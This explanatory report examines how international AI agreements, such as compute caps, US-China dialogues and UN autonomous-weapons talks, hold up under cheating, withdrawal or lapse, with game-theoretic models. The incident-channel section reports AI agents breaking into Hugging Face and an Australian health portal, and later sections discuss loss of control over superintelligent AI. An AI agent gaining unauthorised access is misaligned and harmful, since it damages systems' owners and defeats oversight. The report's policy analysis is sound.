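# How long international AI frameworks last when states cheat or ignore them, and what follows if they collapse

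## What is an international AI framework, and in what ways can it fail?

An international AI framework is any set of rules, commitments or procedures on artificial intelligence that states agree on. It can be a long treaty or a spoken understanding between two leaders. The most ambitious proposals would limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that neither will let anyone on its territory train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and it takes a lot of compute, or processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Among the leading models of 2025, the cap would have allowed OpenAI's GPT-5, trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, but not xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Both estimates come from Epoch AI, a research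 institute that tracks AI models, which marks them as speculative.

A year later, A's satellites photograph a large new data centre in B with far more electrical power than B has declared. B answers that the site only runs finished models for customers, which the agreement permits. If B is training an oversized model there while claiming to respect the cap, it is cheating. B may instead be keeping the rule for now while preparing for a breakout, which is a fast move, open or secret, from compliance to the forbidden capability. The time B would need for that move is its breakout time. To find out what B is doing, A needs verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping the rules. A also has to watch C, a non-party. C never joined the agreement, so it has no obligations under it, however large its training runs.

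*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap much like this one, with the NATO states and China as parties and some weaker AI developers outside it. Finke points out that such a cap slows AI progress but doesn't stop it, because better data and algorithms continue to improve the results developers get from the same number of operations.

### Four kinds of framework

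The agreement between A and B is a treaty, and its cap is a binding rule, meaning that each state is legally required to follow it. Other frameworks are looser.

| Kind | Whom it binds | To what | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that join, including their later governments | Legal duties in an agreed text | Inspectors, a treaty body or the parties themselves |
| Political declaration | The governments that endorse it, politically but not in law | Commitments, often in general words | Usually no appointed body; other governments and the public compare words with conduct |
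| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law, contract or buyer requires it | Detailed specifications for building, testing or labelling a system | Auditors and testing laboratories |
| Leaders' understanding | In practice, the leaders who reached it, while they hold office | Whatever each believes the other promised | Mostly each side's intelligence services |

A framework's practical effect does not depend only on its legal force. A treaty may rest on little more than trust if it has no inspectors, and a standard with no legal force can shape what every company builds if large buyers insist on it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose relying on such standards in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people,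 with some autonomy.) They think traditional arms control suits AI badly because civilian and military systems often work identically, so inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets. They want a cartel of leading states and companies, rather than a universal treaty, to enforce common standards, such as verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware, that would let outsiders recognise a military system. Companies would join partly to avoid losing access to lucrative markets.

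### Six ways of failing

A fears secret cheating, in which B trains a model above the cap in an undeclared data centre and reports only its smaller runs. B could also violate the cap openly, for example by announcing a model trained at ten times the cap. Or it could stretch an ambiguous term. If the text limits "a training run", B might train one model in three successive stages, each just under the cap, and count them as three runs. B can then claim, perhaps sincerely, that it has complied.

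The other three failures need not involve any breach. First, a state may stay outside the framework, as when C never signs and its leading company trains a model five times the size of any that A or B allows. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in this way. Second, a party may withdraw lawfully, as when A gives notice, waits out the required period and then starts an oversized run. Third, the framework may lapse, either because the cap expires when A and B cannot agree to renew it, or because B suspends the cap for a time without leaving. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, and the treaty later expired.

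International law limits when a state may leave a treaty. A withdrawal clause is the treaty article that sets out how, and with what notice, a party may lawfully leave. Several arms treaties let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The other parties may dispute that claim, and many still dispute North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For a treaty with no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies default rules, which Finke quotes. Article 54 lets a party leave if all the others consent. Article 56 gives it no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies that right. Article 62 also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential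 basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

Finke thinks a non-party with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties could meet the conditions of Article 62. In the example, C's decision to stay outside would then give A a lawful reason to leave. A weakness of this argument is that the change has to be unforeseen, and negotiators who have read papers such as Finke's would struggle to claim that they had not foreseen it.

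These distinctions matter because a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another. More inspectors help against secret cheating but are of little use against an open violation, where everyone knows the facts and the doubt is whether anyone will punish it. A state punished for stretching a term will see the punishment as unjust, so a tighter definition and a body that can settle disputes over it are better remedies. Penalties for breach don't apply to C, which has promised nothing, so A and B would have to offer it something or put pressure on it from outside the agreement. If the agreement is due to expire, talks on renewal need to begin before companies start planning for what they will do afterward. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the last months of a cap preparing for a larger effort.

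A remedy can also make a different failure more likely. If A and B make withdrawal very hard, a government that changes its mind about AI may break the rules instead, which is why Finke counts preserving sovereignty among the things a good agreement needs. Finke's design lasts five years, with a possible two-year extension, and lets a party leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The notice period is four months because the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the parties would have time to respond if a non-party started to build. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no non-party had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

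### What it means for a framework to last

A framework is durable if it keeps changing what states do, which is much harder than remaining in force. The 194 parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change owed new reports on their emission targets by February 2025, but Finke notes that only 57 had submitted one by September of that year. This shows that an agreement can remain in force while most of its parties miss one of its requirements, though a late report does not prove that a government has done nothing about its emissions.

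An AI cap could lose its effect even while everyone obeyed it. If better algorithms made the feared capability achievable with 10^25 operations, A and B could both keep to a limit of 10^26 indefinitely and the cap would restrain neither. A cap may also restrain only one side. Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a large Chinese model of 2025, is 1.5 × 10^25 operations, though this figure is also speculative. A limit of 10^26 would have allowed that model but ruled out Grok 4. A useful test of durability is whether any state would act differently if the framework disappeared tomorrow. By the same test, an agreement that ends because it has achieved its purpose has not failed.

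### What the race is for, and who is ahead

Such agreements are strained by the competition they are meant to restrain. In an unmanaged race, states compete to build more capable AI with no agreed limits, no verification and no working way to slow down together. There is less agreement on what would count as winning. The volume edited by Kreps and colleagues sets no common definition of the race for its contributors, and it cites another analysis that counts five separate races between the United States and China.

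States stand to gain economically from AI. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, described Chinese policymakers as seeking a general-purpose technology for industry, health care and public services rather than AGI. He added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. AI can also help states carry out cyber operations and, in what may be its largest benefit, speed up AI research. Both uses depend on programming. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that AI research is mostly software work, so a model that codes on its own can help build its successor, and that an exploit is code aimed at someone else's system. If AI-driven research let a small lead grow by itself, the leader might become impossible to catch. A government that expects this will find a cap on frontier training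 far harder to accept than a government that mainly wants better factories.

The United States and China are the main competitors in AI, and private companies build most of the systems. Leading developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in China. The American companies have far more resources. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

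Estimates of how far China trails in capability differ widely. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said Moonshot's new model had all but erased the American lead, after it beat American rivals in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what a website's visitors see. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the difference at 3% on LiveBench, a set of test questions and tasks, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4.

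A gap of a few per cent between two models' test scores may represent many months of work, because strong models all score near the top of an easy test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) corrected for this when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θ_i − δ_j), where θ is ability, δ is difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Hard tasks distinguish strong models better than easy tasks do.

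On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that the American agency CAISI had kept private, they scored 44% and 78%. Over the whole suite, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so its odds were at least twelve times better. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the gap appeared to be about two months. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, which lessens the concern that an American agency might be biased.

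Kimi K3 fared similarly in a narrower trial. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, appeared within a week of the Axios article. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber skills.

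Chinese AI models trail American ones by about seven months in 2026, on the best single estimate, with six to nine a reasonable range. Seven months is Epoch AI's average since 2023, a period in which the gap has varied between four and 14 months and every frontier model has been American. ChinaTalk would add about two months because American companies often hold back their best models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* also gives nine months as a possible gap, if tighter rules on renting American chips and new barriers to distillation take hold. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, probably keeps the lag smaller than it would otherwise be. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work ChinaTalk cites, estimates that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in compute should be worth 13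 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap.

No estimate of the American lead in AI will settle how much delay a government can tolerate. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* finds that people in Washington rarely name a lead that would be enough. In Qian's account, they also consider China's talent, data and electricity with concern, although China cannot turn its abundant power into useful compute without the advanced chips it lacks. If the leader stood still under a framework's cap while the other side cheated unnoticed for seven months, then at recent rates of progress the whole lead could be gone.

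### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no state gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by building up quickly (arms-race stability). States A and B have both if, even when relations are bad, neither fears that waiting will ruin it.

The suspicious data centre could damage both. If A believes that B is about to break out, A has a reason to start its own oversized run at once, and B, seeing this, has a reason to hurry. If A also believes that B's next model could disarm it, A may consider a preventive attack to stop B from gaining that capability. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do, so the fear of an AI-enabled first strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. A might therefore destroy a data centre that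 B had used only to serve customers.

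## What AI rules between states exist now, and how firmly do they bind?

No cap like the one between A and B exists as of early December 2026. The United States and China have not agreed to limit the size of a training run, the capability of a model or the amount of compute a country may hold, and neither has any wider group of states. Governments have mostly agreed to discuss risks, to warn each other of accidents and to keep people involved in decisions to use force. Few of these commitments are legally binding. The rules that are binding either predate modern AI or exclude its military uses.

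| Framework | What it requires | Legally binding? | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Humans control the decision to use them | No | No appointed body | No agreed consequence |
| US-China AI dialogue, 2026 | Exchange views on risks and benefits | No | The two governments | The talks lapse |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Set up a line for AI incidents | No | The two governments | No agreed consequence |
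| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | By the American account, humans take part in major military decisions | No, and no joint text is known | No appointed body | No agreed consequence |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Legal review, testing, senior oversight, a way to switch systems off | No | Each state checks itself | Criticism from other states |
| REAIM summit documents, 2023 to 2026 | General principles for military AI | No | Each state checks itself | Criticism from other states |
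| UN mandate on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Experts develop an instrument within two years | Its legal status is still open | States in the weapons convention | The talks stall |
| International humanitarian law | Protect civilians in war, whatever the weapon | Yes | States, courts and investigators | State responsibility, war crimes trials |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Protect human rights and democracy when using AI | Yes, for its parties once in force | A conference of the parties | Talks between parties, remedies at home |
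| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Report on the science and discuss it | No | The General Assembly | States owe nothing they could breach |

### The United States and China

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Радио Китай*, a summary of a Chinese radio report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, describes a discussion of technical risks and global governance in which China also objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. That November, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under human control, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting.

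A state would plainly violate the 2024 statement if it let a computer system launch nuclear weapons with no person deciding. A harder case is an AI system that combines radar and satellite data, predicts that missiles will land in ten minutes and recommends a response to the president. The president still decides, but with little besides the system's advice to go on, and neither government has said whether that counts as human control. Outsiders would struggle to detect even a plain violation, because states guard their launch procedures closely. The statement may well hold anyway, since few leaders want to give up the power to launch, but for the same reason it may change very little of what either state does.

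President Trump's administration resumed the talks in May 2026. Around the time of his visit to Beijing, the US and China agreed to a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), which cited a shared fear that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own list of results.

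The two lists differ slightly. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". In both, the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and the governments promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

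The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers use it to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities. The White House said the US and China had agreed to the new term. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The difference in meaning does no harm while the two governments are only talking. In a treaty it could be a serious loophole, because a party could claim that a rule on "super intelligence" didn't cover the ordinary image-recognition software in a drone.

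The dialogue requires so little that a government could hardly violate it except by refusing to meet. Even so, it's unclear whether the meeting between Trump and Xi in the Chinese city of Shenzhen was the promised exchange. The Korea Times took the November date to refer to that meeting. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But press accounts of Shenzhen describe a meeting of the two leaders rather than a round of expert talks.

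#### What would the incident channel have to report?

The incident channel could be more useful, but its rules have not been published and may not have been written. Bessent said the next step was to define protocols for critical threats, including uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Qazinform, *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

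Two incidents from 2026 show how that definition would affect what must be reported. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a warning would likely be triggered if an agent gained unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. The United States would then have had to tell China about Hugging Face, but not about the Australian portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that definition, the United States might not have had to report either incident.

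Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company shuts down a hospital in Ohio and China's government says nothing for two weeks. American officials couldn't show that China had broken a promise, because no published rule sets a threshold or a deadline for reporting such incidents. China's government might not have known about the shutdown. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments.

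A channel with such loose rules may still be worth having. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, and that dialogue can still help each government understand the risks. In a crisis, a phone call explaining that a cyberattack was an accident could matter a great deal, even if no rule required it. But the other government would have to believe the explanation, and the caller might have to reveal how its systems work. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

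#### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

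No joint text seems to exist. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. China's account is also much more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems.

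The two accounts are compatible, since keeping all AI under human control would include military AI. Xi may have accepted exactly what Bessent described. But a Chinese official could later say that Xi only restated a general principle, and nothing the Chinese government has published would contradict that. Xi had already called for human control of AI at the White House in September.

Bessent's words are also ambiguous, because his first phrase covers "any" military decision that AI makes and his second covers only major actions. If a general approved an operation at dawn and 500 drones then chose their own targets until dusk, a human would have been involved in launching the operation, but no human would have chosen any of the targets. Centrum.cz asks whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each attack, and the American government hasn't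 answered. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Under either reading, a state would violate the understanding if it let software start a war with no person involved. Almost any lesser case is open to dispute. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human who approves every recommendation within two seconds would satisfy Bessent's words but provide very little control.

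The lack of definitions also makes it hard to judge what the United States is doing. In September, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, compares this with two bills from Senator Mark Kelly that aim to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American military. Congress has passed neither bill. The new command could be consistent with the Shenzhen understanding or could undermine it, depending on who has to approve what. A law like those Kelly proposes could bind American forces more firmly than the understanding does, but it would not bind China.

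Trump and Xi may soon have a chance to confirm or clarify the understanding in writing at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi plans to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), but as of early December the summit has not yet taken place. Separately, the US and Chinese militaries have agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. The memorandum could help in an incident involving autonomous weapons, though Xinhua's summary doesn't mention AI.

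### Military AI beyond the two leaders

Other states have written longer texts about military AI, though China has stayed out of most of them. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The revision dropped the first version's call for human control over nuclear weapons decisions. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration. They commit to conduct legal reviews of military AI, test it, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

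An endorsing state would plainly depart from the declaration if it fielded an AI weapon with no legal review and no way to shut it down. Other governments would rarely find out, because armies keep most test results and legal reviews secret. A state that published its reviews would give its allies some reason to trust that it complies. The declaration may do more to spread good habits among friendly armies than to restrain a rival.

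The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) were meant to include more countries, but the two states with the most advanced AI, the United States and China, stopped endorsing the summit documents as these became more specific. Both supported the general call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

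#### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The UN talks have a narrower subject, autonomous weapons. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Some of these weapons use no AI, and many military drones aren't autonomous, because a remote operator chooses their targets.

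These weapons already fall under binding rules. International humanitarian law, which governs how armies may fight, requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander who sent a weapon that couldn't tell soldiers from civilians into a crowded town would break that law and could face trial for a war crime. A single strike on the wrong building would be harder to judge, because investigators would have to work out whether the commander was reckless or the system had failed in a way that nobody could have foreseen.

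For 13 years, governments have discussed adding rules on autonomous weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 parties, and its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The seventh review conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and finished early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters.

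The convention's parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the Guardian's, reports that Russia drew out the talks to prevent stricter limits. The final compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate".

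Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It told governments to act on the call of 163 states, which had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The parties had never before agreed to develop an instrument, which supports Nakamitsu's view. But the mandate binds them to very little, since a state could object to every draft until 2028 without violating it.

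The United States and Russia have long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. They would add that a new treaty can't settle in advance whether a weapon is lawful in a particular strike, because that depends on how a commander uses it. Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules are too general for an engineer or a commander to know how much human control is enough. Supporters could leave the consensus forum and write a treaty among themselves, as other governments did with landmines in the 1990s. That would produce clear rules sooner, but the United States, Russia and Israel probably wouldn't join.

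Enforcement of the existing convention isn't strong either. Nakamitsu said procedural disputes had prevented the conference from reviewing how the parties were carrying out its rules, at a time when civilian casualties were rising.

### Wider frameworks

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature the first international treaty devoted to AI. Its parties must ensure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must offer remedies to people those uses harm. The treaty takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. The United States signed under Biden, but a signature alone does not make it a party.

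A government that ratified the convention would clearly violate it by using AI to deny citizens a fair trial and giving them no remedy. The parties report on what they have done, meet to discuss it, and settle disputes mainly by negotiation. National defence falls outside the convention, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. The convention also sets no limit on how capable a model may be. Two parties could therefore race to build the most powerful military AI without violating it.

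The UN General Assembly created two further bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss the subject. The panel covers only non-military AI and can't inspect data centres or demand records from companies. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. A state can't really violate this arrangement, but it can ignore the findings. Shared evidence might still help governments agree on what a later rule should cover.

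Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI. This would address a gap, because almost none of the commitments above provides for checks by anyone outside the states concerned. But the body would need something definite to measure. It could compare a training run with a numerical cap far more easily than it could judge whether a human was sufficiently "involved" in a drone strike.

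### What governments say they want

Trump told the Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. In September he had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he has dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Yet after Shenzhen he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports. These statements are consistent if Trump objects to global bodies and expensive limits but accepts a few rules agreed directly with China. His domestic policy also relies on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September.

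The American case against a broader agreement is about defence as well as profit. Bessent said that attackers already use Chinese models and that the best protection is for American companies to stay at the frontier. If he is right, a limit that slowed those companies would leave the United States more exposed to anyone who ignored it. He sees no conflict between this position and the Shenzhen understanding, because a country can build AI as fast as it likes and still require a person to approve a major attack.

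China's government calls for cooperation and human control while rejecting a slowdown in AI development. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, Xi said in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. China's position can be consistent, because a state can accept rules about who controls AI without accepting rules about how fast anyone builds it. A country in second place also has reason to fear that a slowdown would keep it there, especially while American export controls restrict its supply of chips. A sceptic would answer that calling for human control commits China to nothing until it says which systems it would change.

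The European Union supports an international agreement. Its own AI Act already places extra duties on companies whose models exceed 10^25 training operations, though it doesn't forbid such models. European governments have a strong interest in wider rules, since an accident or a war caused by American or Chinese AI could hurt Europe too. They would also give up less under a cap on frontier training than the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. The EU can offer market access and help write common standards, but its support can't replace the consent of the American and Chinese governments.

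## Why would a state break the rules, or ignore rules that bind only its rival?

Today's frameworks require governments to give up little that they would miss. A cap on training runs, like the one between A and B, would require much more. Each state would have to hold back its own companies for years without being sure that the other was doing the same, and either might gain by cheating in secret. The temptation depends on how long cheating can stay hidden, what the other state can do about it afterwards, and whether winning the race would be worthwhile.

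### Cheating in a repeated game

Game theorists often describe this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In each period, which might be a year, A and B each choose to restrain their AI development or to race. The letters in the table stand for what each outcome is worth to them.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | R for both | S for A, T for B |
| A races | T for A, S for B | P for both |

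T, the temptation, is the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. It is larger than R, the payoff for mutual restraint, which is larger than P, the payoff for mutual racing. S, the payoff for holding back alone, is the smallest. If A and B choose only once, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get P, although both would have preferred R.

Cooperation is more likely if the two states choose again every year, because a state that cheats now can lose the other's cooperation later. According to Xinyuan Dai, this repeated version has shaped much of the research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In that research, institutions help by telling states who is complying, so that each can reward or punish the others.

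Suppose that A will race for ever once it discovers that B has cheated, and that B can cheat for k periods before A notices. Let d be the weight B gives to the next period compared with this one, so that a payoff two periods away counts for d^2 of its value. Permanent restraint is then worth R + dR + d^2 R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Cheating brings T in each of the k hidden periods, worth T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) in total. After that comes permanent racing, worth d^k × P/(1 − d) today. If we multiply everything by (1 − d), B does at least as well by keeping the rule when

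R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + d^k × P, which rearranges to d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Here is an example with illustrative numbers: T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, d = 0.9 and k = 2. Restraint is worth 3/0.1 = 30. Cheating brings 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 over the two hidden periods, and permanent racing adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, for a total of 17.6, so B should keep the rule. The condition for restraint requires d^k to be at least 0.5, and here it is 0.81. Cheating would be the better choice only if B could hide it for at least seven periods, since 0.9^7 is about 0.48. Impatience could also make cheating the better choice. With two hidden periods, d would have to be below about 0.71, and a leader who expects to lose office soon might care that little about the future.

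All of this assumes that A can still punish B when it finds out. In an AI race that may not be true, because a state whose AI systems speed up its own research could get so far ahead in two hidden periods that its rival never catches up. Say that cheating wins B a lasting lead with probability w, and that the lead is worth 100 at the moment the two periods end. If B fails to win it, B gets permanent racing, worth 10 at that moment. The value of cheating is now

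9.5 + 0.81 × [100w + 10(1 − w)] = 17.6 + 72.9w.

This exceeds 30 once w is above 12.4/72.9, or about 17%. An agreement that looked very safe can therefore fail if B thinks it has slightly more than a one-in-six chance of winning outright.

The prize is worth 100 only if B can control what it builds. If B's leaders saw a 60% chance of losing control and ending up with nothing, the prize would be worth only 40. Winning it would then be worth 30 more than racing on, down from 90 more, so the term in w would be 0.81 × 30 = 24.3, and the threshold would rise to 12.4/24.3, or about 51%. If the same danger applied to the ordinary race that follows a failed attempt, and cut its value from 10 to 4, the threshold would be about 59%. If the prize were worth less than about 25, B wouldn't cheat even if it were certain to win.

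*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building verification into AI hardware, argues that a framework becomes steadier if cheaters have less chance of getting far ahead. The paper concedes that such an agreement may look fragile, since a state could abandon it suddenly. But a defector would find it harder to build a large lead, and so could expect to gain less from defecting.

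Even imperfect detection can be enough to remove the incentive to cheat. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) solves a related game in which a leading country and a follower agree to pause frontier AI development. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, compliance is worth 2.5 to each country, while a secret advance is worth 3.2 if nobody responds and 1.0 if the rival discovers it in time. If the chance of timely discovery is 32%, the expected value of cheating is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Any greater chance makes cheating worth less than complying. This level of detection is less reassuring about safety, because a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it overrated its own secrecy, would still succeed 68% of the time.

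### The trust dilemma

Some researchers think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for the most powerful AI. Advocates of racing to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts these assumptions for the sake of argument, then argues that they make racing extremely dangerous.

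If A is about to gain the power to disarm B, B has a strong reason to attack A's project before it is finished, and the buildings, power and chips the project needs are hard to hide. If A finishes, its system will be able to defeat every army, including A's own, so losing control of it would threaten A's survival too. Gaining such a military advantage suddenly would also require very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even if A keeps control, the few people who direct the system could overpower the rest of A's political institutions. In the United States, this might end the democracy that the government was racing to protect from China.

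On this view, a well-informed state would rather have mutual restraint than win alone. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each state for mutual restraint and 1 to each for mutual racing, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures, but their argument requires the order given here.) They call this a trust dilemma, in which neither state wants to cheat on a rival that is complying, but each would race if it expected the other to.

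If A thinks B will show restraint with probability q, then restraint is worth 10q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Because mutual restraint is worth so much, A can accept quite poor verification. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, A would need to be at least 50% confident that B would show restraint.

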